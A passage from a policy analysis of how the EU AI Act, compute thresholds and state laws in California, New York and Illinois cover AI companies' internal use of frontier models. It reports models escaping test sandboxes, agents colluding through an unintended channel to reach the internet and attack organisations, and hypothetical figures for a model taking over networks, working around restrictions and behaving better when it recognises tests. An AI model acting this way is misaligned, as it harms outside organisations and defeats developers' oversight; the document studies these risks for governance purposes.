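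The claim's success depends on the meaning of "scientific". Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, and the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes pilot plants and improvements to full-scale production. By analogy, he would exempt small experiments, such as training a model to have a known flaw so that researchers can study it, but not the use of AI to improve the next commercial model.

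Developers can draw their own analogy with the General Data Protection Regulation, which, as Pistillo notes, calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded work. Almost everything an AI company does would fit that description. Pistillo's reading suits the AI Act better, because much of recital 25 would be redundant if all product research were scientific. But the analogy with the chemicals law is imperfect, because that law was written for substances that officials can weigh.

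Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as covering work before internal deployment and ending when staff start using the system for real tasks.

The duty to notify raises another difficulty, because the Commission wants to hear about a model before training, when no one has placed it on any market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers must notify when developing a model with systemic risk. But the guidelines' explanation of who had to notify in August 2025 refers to companies training or planning a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A developer that planned from the start to keep a model for its own staff could say that it had no such intention. The Commission would first have to learn of the plan, then argue that the planned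 internal use was itself a way of placing the model on the market.

### What the Code of Practice asks about internal use

The notification contains little about use, but the EU asks for more in its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the code can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following the code's measures, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows them.

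Signatories send the Commission a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.1, as Pistillo quotes it, the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A developer should therefore disclose if its model writes training code, monitors other models for misbehaviour or grades their test answers. The developer must also describe the versions it sells or uses and how their risks and safeguards differ, which should reveal an internal version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

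Under Measure 7.3, developers are to give a high-level description of how they intend to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it when they assess a model.

These questions come closer to AI research automation than anything in Biden's order. But they only require descriptions, so a developer could truthfully answer Measure 7.1 with a paragraph saying its researchers use the model for coding and evaluation. None of the wording Pistillo quotes requires developers to report the share of research done by AI, the inference compute used for it, or an estimate of the research speedup.

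The bigger weakness is timing because, as Kwon and Casper point out, the code ties Model Reports to placing a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Commission would mainly receive reports of serious incidents and the developer's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. If Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview in Europe after its six weeks of internal use, a Model Report could have described those weeks only after most of them had passed. The code does require updates when a model's abilities change materially, for instance because it gets new tools or more inference compute, but the developer decides what is material, and a long series of small changes might never trigger an update.

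Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. The Commission's list of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the Model Reports. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. It has warned them that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

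### The first inquiries, after the summer's break-ins

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that the Commission's AI Office had a unit of 36 people for this work.

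The AI Office's first cases arose from AI models that escaped their test environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

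Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin five days later, she named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used as topics, but not how much of a company's research is done by AI. She did not identify the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did the same day.

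The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officials also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

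The companies' best defence may be the exemption for testing. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act applied to the incidents, since both took place during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The answer may depend on which models were involved. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout a model's life. The European Commission considers that life to begin with the large pretraining run and to include every later version. If a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission has a good argument that these duties applied during the test. Its case against OpenAI is harder if, as Mills reported, unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission might then have to show that OpenAI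 was developing those models for the European market, or was already using them internally in a way that brought them under the Act.

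## Why training-compute thresholds miss internal use

Biden's order and the EU's AI Act both use training compute to pick out the models that developers must report. Lawmakers had good reasons for this choice, and *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets them out. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Companies that rent out chips can see how heavily a customer uses them without learning how its model works. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level does not affect universities and most start-ups. And a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a worse model.

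Thresholds use training compute mainly because more of it tends to produce a more capable model. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation spent on training and how well the model predicts text. Better prediction usually brings better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each of these relationships is approximate, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

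None of these reasons concerns what a company does with the model afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the American and European thresholds with Britain's emerging code of practice and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on inference compute. This is correct about what triggers the duties, but once a model is covered by the EU's Code of Practice, the developer is still expected to take inference compute into account.

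### A month of internal use, in FLOP

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer trains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 8.3 × 10^13 tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those that it uses for any given token, which is a word or part of a word. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6. The training run therefore takes

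6 × 10^11 × (8.3 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is five times the European threshold but half the American one, so Biden's order would not have required a report on the model.

The developer then puts 10,000 copies to work on its next model. Each copy writes 100 tokens a second, day and night, for 30 days, and together they write about 2.6 × 10^12 tokens. Running a model takes only 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the parameters stay fixed. The month's work comes to

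2 × 10^11 × (2.6 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about 1% of the training compute, and it doesn't count toward any threshold. Even if a law added internal use to the training total, the developer could run all 10,000 copies for about eight years before the total reached 10^26 FLOP.

The order's separate threshold for computing clusters would not have covered this work either. About 2,000 Nvidia H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could do it in a month, whereas a reportable cluster needed roughly 100,000. At the $1.80 per chip per hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, renting the chips for that month would cost about $2.6 million.

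The estimate leaves out the text that the copies read, and AI agents often read much more than they write. If each copy read ten tokens for every one it wrote, and reading a token took as much compute as writing one, the month would take about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still only a ninth of the training compute.

Commercial systems, by contrast, apparently tend to use more computation in deployment than in training, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in an appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Because customers account for so much of a company's inference compute, the total can be very large and still reveal little about its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests asking companies to report how they divide their compute among training, experiments, internal inference and customers. If internal inference grew faster than customer use, that would point to automation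 and not just to a growing business. Companies probably track most of this already, to control costs and plan data centres, though they would have to agree on the categories.

### Better results from the same model

In the example, the model's abilities stay the same all month. In practice, a developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. This is called inference scaling. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the same argument, Ord (2025) works out what it means for regulators.

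Ord estimates that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. The earlier version turns this into a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would then perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP,

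or nearly 10^27. The invented developer would need far less. With ten times more inference per answer, its model would perform as if it had taken 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, well above the American line.

Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in computation, and that they are largest for work with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Much AI research consists of programming, so the second limit offers little reassurance. Companies are also raising the limits. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

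On the same chips, a developer that uses 100 times more compute on each answer can run only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to soften a new model's immediate effect on the outside world, since the company cannot deploy it everywhere at once. But an AI developer may give its own research first claim on scarce chips, and then a few copies using a lot of compute each could matter a great deal. Ord adds that inference is easier than training to spread over several data centres, so officials who watch only the largest sites will see less of it.

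### Training after pretraining

Training has also become harder to separate from use. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. This advice is now outdated because later stages can take a larger share of compute. Erben and colleagues put them at roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. If the invented developer did the same, its total would double to about 10^26 FLOP, and whether it had to report would depend on which stages the law counted.

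Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to attempt a task before it can receive a reward. A developer could have its agents fix real bugs in company software and later train on the records of their work, which makes it unclear whether the original work should count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a harder version of the problem, in which models learn continuously while in use. If a law counted all of these models' computation as training, it would soon cover almost everything, but excluding that computation would leave out how the models improved.

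Training-compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on its outputs. Training the student this way takes much less computation than teaching it the same abilities from scratch, so it may fall below a threshold that the teacher exceeded.

Companies can also repeat the process. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its model suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the model thousands of times to look further ahead, which made the program play much better than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the slower combination of model and search would choose, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Within 72 hours the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion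 Lee Sedol. After 40 days the model played at a professional level even without the search.

If this worked for language models, a company could improve its best system quickly without releasing anything. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory manage it, and he thought the lack of results was a reason for caution. The computation would count as training and might well exceed the EU's threshold, but Ord takes the narrow reading of the AI Act, in which oversight begins only on release. He concludes that governments should require companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

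### How a developer can shrink the count

When a compute threshold determines who is regulated, companies have a reason to keep their count low. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe several ways to do so. They consider distillation, in which one model helps train another, the most pressing, because guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lets a developer leave out the compute used to train the first model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded the cost of training R1, the stronger model that helped train it.

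A developer might also leave out computation repeated after a crash, or branches of training that it abandoned. It could publish a half-finished model, then treat that model as a free public resource and count only the computation used to finish it. Or it could switch between human-written data, which costs money but requires no computation, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but requires a lot of computation.

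Casper and colleagues would count all the cost and compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including teacher models and data preparation. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, and open resources unless the developer had released them within about the previous six months. Developers would file itemised accounts that justified every estimate and exemption. Passing either a cost threshold or a compute threshold would trigger the duty, so a company could not avoid it by substituting one for the other. They want regulators to revise the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

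These rules would close loopholes but do little to reveal internal use. Suppose the developer in our example had to count the month's work by its 10,000 copies towards the compute of the next model. If that model were the same size, the total would rise by about 1%, even though the work could have changed the model's whole design. A rise that small is less than the error in most estimates.

### A fixed line and a moving target

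Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year (another invented figure), the developer could match its 5 × 10^25 FLOP model three years later with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that automated AI research could speed up this decline by finding more efficient designs. The threshold would then work worst where internal use had succeeded most. They imagine a model above the threshold that does most of the work of discovering a new architecture, which the developer uses to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the successor is covered because of its origins, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work or if the successor then discovers another architecture. It could write answers into law,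 but it would have to do so before knowing how the research would go.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with efficiency gains but cover more and more models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP instead, because they thought 10^25 already covered too many older models for officials to examine. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would either review it twice a year or tie it to the largest known training run. This is sensible advice for a regulator short of staff, but it would put the hypothetical model below both thresholds.

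Another weakness is that a model crosses even a well-placed threshold only once. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with more training on company data, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change looked important. Staff can also copy the system and adapt each copy to a different job. Products change too, but customers want stable versions, which outsiders can examine. Internal systems may have no stable versions, and nobody may be able to say when an experiment became something the company relied on.

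### Keeping the threshold as a first filter

Researchers disagree on how to address these problems. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some support compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler meant the threshold to be a first filter that helps officials find the few models that deserve a closer look. What the developer must do then depends on tests and risk assessments. Heim and Koessler compare this with US environmental regulation, where officials check the concentration of a contaminant before they order a full risk assessment. Some errors are acceptable in such a filter as long as it is easy to apply and nobody relies on it alone.

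Ord's argument is the most damaging to the thresholds, but he does not want to drop them. Large models benefit from inference scaling too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference, though he admits this would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

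Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to the worry about secret training runs by arguing that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when it stands a good chance of being caught. Even if that is true, the developer in the example could report its training compute accurately and still have no duty to mention the 10,000 copies.

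### Other triggers

Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference compute as one possible trigger. It would at least measure use, and they think companies would find it hard to game. But the limit would be difficult to set. One low enough to catch the invented month would also catch a lot of routine work, and a large amount of inference is not necessarily dangerous. As an alternative, they discuss asking what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This is closer to what governments want to know, but officials would have to take the company's word for the answer.

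A revenue threshold is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts and many have auditors. It can spare small firms from paperwork, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has automated much of its research and has no product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on research spending. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. The month in the example costs far less than that, but a developer that spends more than $1 billion overall is covered whatever it trains and however it uses the result. One objection is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that such tricks would be obvious with so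 few companies at the frontier. They admit that they have a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers.

Capability tests are a poor way to decide who must report, though they seem the most direct. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop and update a definition of frontier models based on capabilities relevant to the risks. But a developer cannot test a model before training it, and Heim and Koessler warn that companies can choose flattering tests or train models to do badly on tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look. Capability tests are still useful once a company is covered.

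Combining triggers covers more companies if meeting any one is enough, but fewer if a company must meet them all. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would cover only companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. It counts internal use as deployment and would have the regulator adjust the compute threshold regularly. Yet it would miss the invented developer, however much that developer spent, unless it had also trained a larger model. If either condition were enough, as Casper and colleagues propose for cost and compute, heavy spending alone would bring the developer in.

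A law's trigger can also be chosen separately from the duties it imposes, and for internal use the duties matter more. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered company report regularly on major new capabilities in any system it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between. Officials would not have to decide whether the March version of an internal system was a new model, because the company would have to report either way. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could impose these duties and still use training compute as its trigger, by covering any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. After one such training run, the duties would apply to everything the company did, including a month of work by 10,000 copies of a smaller model.

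## State laws that require reports on internal use

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will apply from 1 January 2027. All three use training compute to decide which companies are covered, but a covered company must report regularly even if it releases nothing.

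### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to report on internal use, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales is exempt.

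The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so a model distilled from that teacher may still fall below the threshold.

The threshold also determines which models a developer's reports must cover. The reports have to cover its "frontier models", which are those whose own training passed 10^26 operations. If a developer has trained one model above the threshold and uses 10,000 copies of a smaller one below it for research, the law covers the company, but the company can leave the smaller model out of its reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would also have covered a company on the basis of a single large training run, but the reports would have included both models.

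California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update these definitions.

### The summary of risks from internal use

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, and does not need the office's agreement.

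SB 53 requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not specify what the developer must test or how often. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. How much Cal OES learns therefore depends heavily on how demanding the framework is. A company whose framework called for one assessment per model might have little to summarise after the first quarter.

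Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the law. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
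- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so the definition includes risks from models that never leave the company. But an internal model would not pose a catastrophic risk just because it doubled the speed of AI research. The developer would have to discuss the speedup only if its assessment linked the speedup to one of the listed dangers, for example because staff no longer had time to check the model's work.

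### Secrecy, incidents and fines

SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries from California's public records law and requires Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The law allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries, so legislators may not see them. Even the incident reports that reach legislators may be redacted to protect what companies describe as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

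A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury. Theft of a model's weights, even those of a company's best unreleased model, counts only if it results in death or injury. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

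This definition could be hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had switched off safeguards to test its AI agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, the incident would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, and communicating through an unintended channel is not obviously deception. If it is, the exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception.

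A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a summary, misses an incident deadline, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and a developer accused of making a false statement has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, while the EU's fines can reach 3% of revenue.

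### What is known of the first filings

On the default schedule, a developer covered since 1 January 2026 would have sent three summaries by the end of September. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal where companies can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page gives no count of either and no names of companies that have filed.

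Cal OES must produce annual reports from January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents. They need not reveal how many developers sent summaries of internal use or what those summaries contained. SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended version, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original text with language that follows California's law closely, often word for word. Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026, SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures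 Act*. The three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in how closely the state supervises the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
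| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York, the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Narayan proposes that the office share confidential AI reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The developers pay the office's costs, and the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register.

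The office is still small. The governor announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November the Attorney General set up a separate unit to enforce the law. By then the office had opened registration, which large developers must complete by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

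The RAISE Act applies only to models that are at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York. It would not cover a model that a company uses only at its California headquarters. If researchers in a Manhattan office used the same model, New York could argue that the model was operating partly in the state.

Illinois's main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no counterpart in California or New York. Each year a large developer must hire an outside firm in which it has no financial interest and give that firm whatever material it reasonably needs. The audit covers the section of the law on both the safety framework and the internal-use summary, so an auditor could compare a summary with the assessment behind it. But the auditor's task is to check compliance, and a developer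 could fully comply with a weak framework.

The Illinois duties begin in an odd order. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, explains that most of the law takes effect in 2027 but the framework and audit duties begin later. The summary duty has no later date, so developers will apparently have to send Illinois summaries for a year before the state requires them to publish how they make the assessments. California already requires the same companies to publish this.

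### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may go further than Illinois by having outsiders test the models. Its Senate wants large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The state could then compare the outside assessment with the company's own.

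Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal. OpenAI has warned that the proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, August 2026).

The proposal was not yet law as of 6 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The Senate included it in a large economic development bill, which it passed on 24 July. The House had already passed its own version by 148 votes to 2, with nothing about frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a single text since 30 July. If lawmakers don't agree on a text and pass it by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the bill fails. In early December, one House negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation, while a Senate negotiator was optimistic.

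### What the three laws do not ask

None of the three enacted laws requires a developer to report what share of its research AI does or how much AI speeds up that research. In each law, internal use comes up in the safety framework, the periodic summary, and a question on the incident form about whether the incident was associated with internal use. All of these concern catastrophic risk or incidents. A developer could comply fully without telling the state how much of its code AI writes, how much inference compute its researchers use, or how much time AI saves them.

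Some of this information might still reach officials, because a careful assessment of whether a model could evade control would have to describe the work the model does and who checks it. But each developer decides what to include, and two companies could describe similar systems in ways that officials could not compare.

New York could add questions about AI research automation most easily. The RAISE Act lets its office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the state might not need a new statute. California would probably need to amend SB 53, because it gives Cal OES a much narrower power, to make rules that recognise equivalent federal incident reporting. Illinois and New York can both decide what information goes in a developer's registration, but the laws list only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company could object that questions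 about its research do not belong there. Congress could override the state laws.

### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined the California and New York laws, the EU's rules, and a proposed federal law. They found three recurring gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance, and information asymmetry.

When a law's scope is ambiguous, a company cannot easily tell, or can dispute, whether a duty covers its internal system. In California and New York, a safety framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which might refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its work.

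Kwon and Casper treat this as a critical ambiguity, which seems too strong. The word appears only in the requirement for the framework. The duty to send summaries covers assessments of internal use in general, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling its use limited. A more serious limit is that both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report when it releases a model but not when its staff start using one.

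Static compliance means that the rules are written for a product that changes little between checks, but internal systems often change more than that. Under both laws, the developer decides which modifications are substantial enough to need a new disclosure. The quarterly summary limits how long a change can go unreported, but three months is a long time in AI development. If Claude Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold and Anthropic reported at the end of each calendar quarter, the first summary to include it would have been due on 31 March. That was five weeks after internal use began on 24 February and one week before the public announcement. A company whose quarters ended in mid-February would not have had to report a model first used internally on the same date until mid-May.

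Regulators depend on companies to tell them what models exist. California has to work out for itself which developers its law covers. New York learns this from registration, but registration does not show what models the developers run. The summaries help with that, but they need not include test data, a description of methods or raw logs. In January, Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify a summary under either law. Illinois has since created one by requiring an annual audit, but the audits do not begin until 2028, and an auditor may visit long after a model has changed.

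These gaps can make one another worse. For example, if a developer decides that a month of small changes is not substantial, officials have no data they could use to challenge that decision.

### A common format, applied to one model

None of the state laws sets out what a good summary should contain. In April 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a harmonised standard for reports on the risks of internal use. The standard addresses autonomous misbehaviour, in which the model does something harmful on its own, and misuse of the model by insiders, people with access to the company's systems. For each threat, the report covers means, motive and opportunity.

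Suppose a developer has trained a model called Kestrel with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has no plans to release it. Ten thousand copies write training code and run experiments for the company's researchers. A few staff can also use an unrestricted, helpful-only version. A report on Kestrel might contain the following hypothetical evidence.

| | Autonomous misbehaviour | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Kestrel took over a copy of the company's network in 7 of 20 attempts | Staff with no security training took over the same copy in 5 of 20 attempts with the helpful-only version, and in none without it |
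| Motive | Kestrel worked around a restriction in 11 of 30,000 logged tasks | The company checks the background of new staff, but has no direct measure of intent |
| Opportunity | Kestrel can edit experimental code and start small training runs without approval, while a second model reads its logs | 40 people can use the helpful-only version, and the company logs their sessions but rarely reads them |

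A developer could truthfully summarise the motive figure as "rare". But if each of the 10,000 copies does 20 tasks a day, the same rate produces

200,000 × 11 / 30,000 ≈ 73

workarounds a day. Most might be harmless shortcuts. The company would still need to know how many its monitoring catches, and a regulator would need both the rate and the number of tasks to see the problem.

The evidence on motive is also the weakest. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work, and background checks reveal little about what an employee will do next year. Since Kestrel clearly has the means to do damage, the company's case that the risk is low must rest mainly on limited opportunity. That case is weak for insiders, because 40 people have access to a powerful tool and hardly anyone reviews what they do with it. The company could quickly strengthen its case by cutting the number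 of users or reading more of the logs.

Now suppose that in the next quarter the company lets Kestrel change the main training code without human approval. Kestrel's abilities and behaviour are the same as before, but it has far more opportunity to do harm. A report that covers each factor separately would show this change, but a summary that gives only an overall judgement could describe the risk as low in both quarters, and officials would have no reason to ask about it.

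The standard's insider threat category includes misuse that falls outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. If an employee used Kestrel to plan a cyberattack and supervised every step, the attack would not fit the laws' cyberattack category, which covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. Help with a biological weapon would count even if the employee supervised it closely. A developer that reported only what the statutes require could therefore leave out supervised cyberattacks, one of the more plausible ways for an insider to misuse the model.

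Such a report would cover AI research automation only indirectly. If Kestrel wrote 85% of the training code for its successor, that would bear on opportunity, because a model that writes more code has more places to hide a flaw. Kestrel's effect on the speed of research does not clearly belong under either threat. Officials could read a thorough account of Kestrel's risks without learning whether to expect its successor in a year or in three months.

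## A proposal that forecasters of fast and slow change both support

The state laws do not require companies to report on AI research automation. But the broader demand that AI companies disclose more about their internal work has unusually wide support, both from people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and from people who think it will change the economy about as gradually as electricity did.

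### From a magazine article to a joint essay

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had just disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed, when they wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for Time in October 2024. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Ball was a policy analyst who would later work with Ramakrishnan to propose a threshold based on research spending, and then join the White House science office. The two argued that the public could not sensibly debate regulation while it knew so little about what companies were building. They worried that a company could develop a system with world-changing capabilities almost entirely in secret.

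They proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments. A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without revealing how it had achieved it. It would publish the goals and principles it trained its models to follow. It would also publish its safety cases, meaning its arguments that its models would not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection.

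The first measure is the most relevant to internal use, because the duty would begin when staff observed the capability rather than when the company released the model. Under such a rule, the public might have learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do around the time internal use began, instead of from a leak a month later. But the company's own safety plan would define which capabilities were major, and the company would not have to disclose how much research the model was doing.

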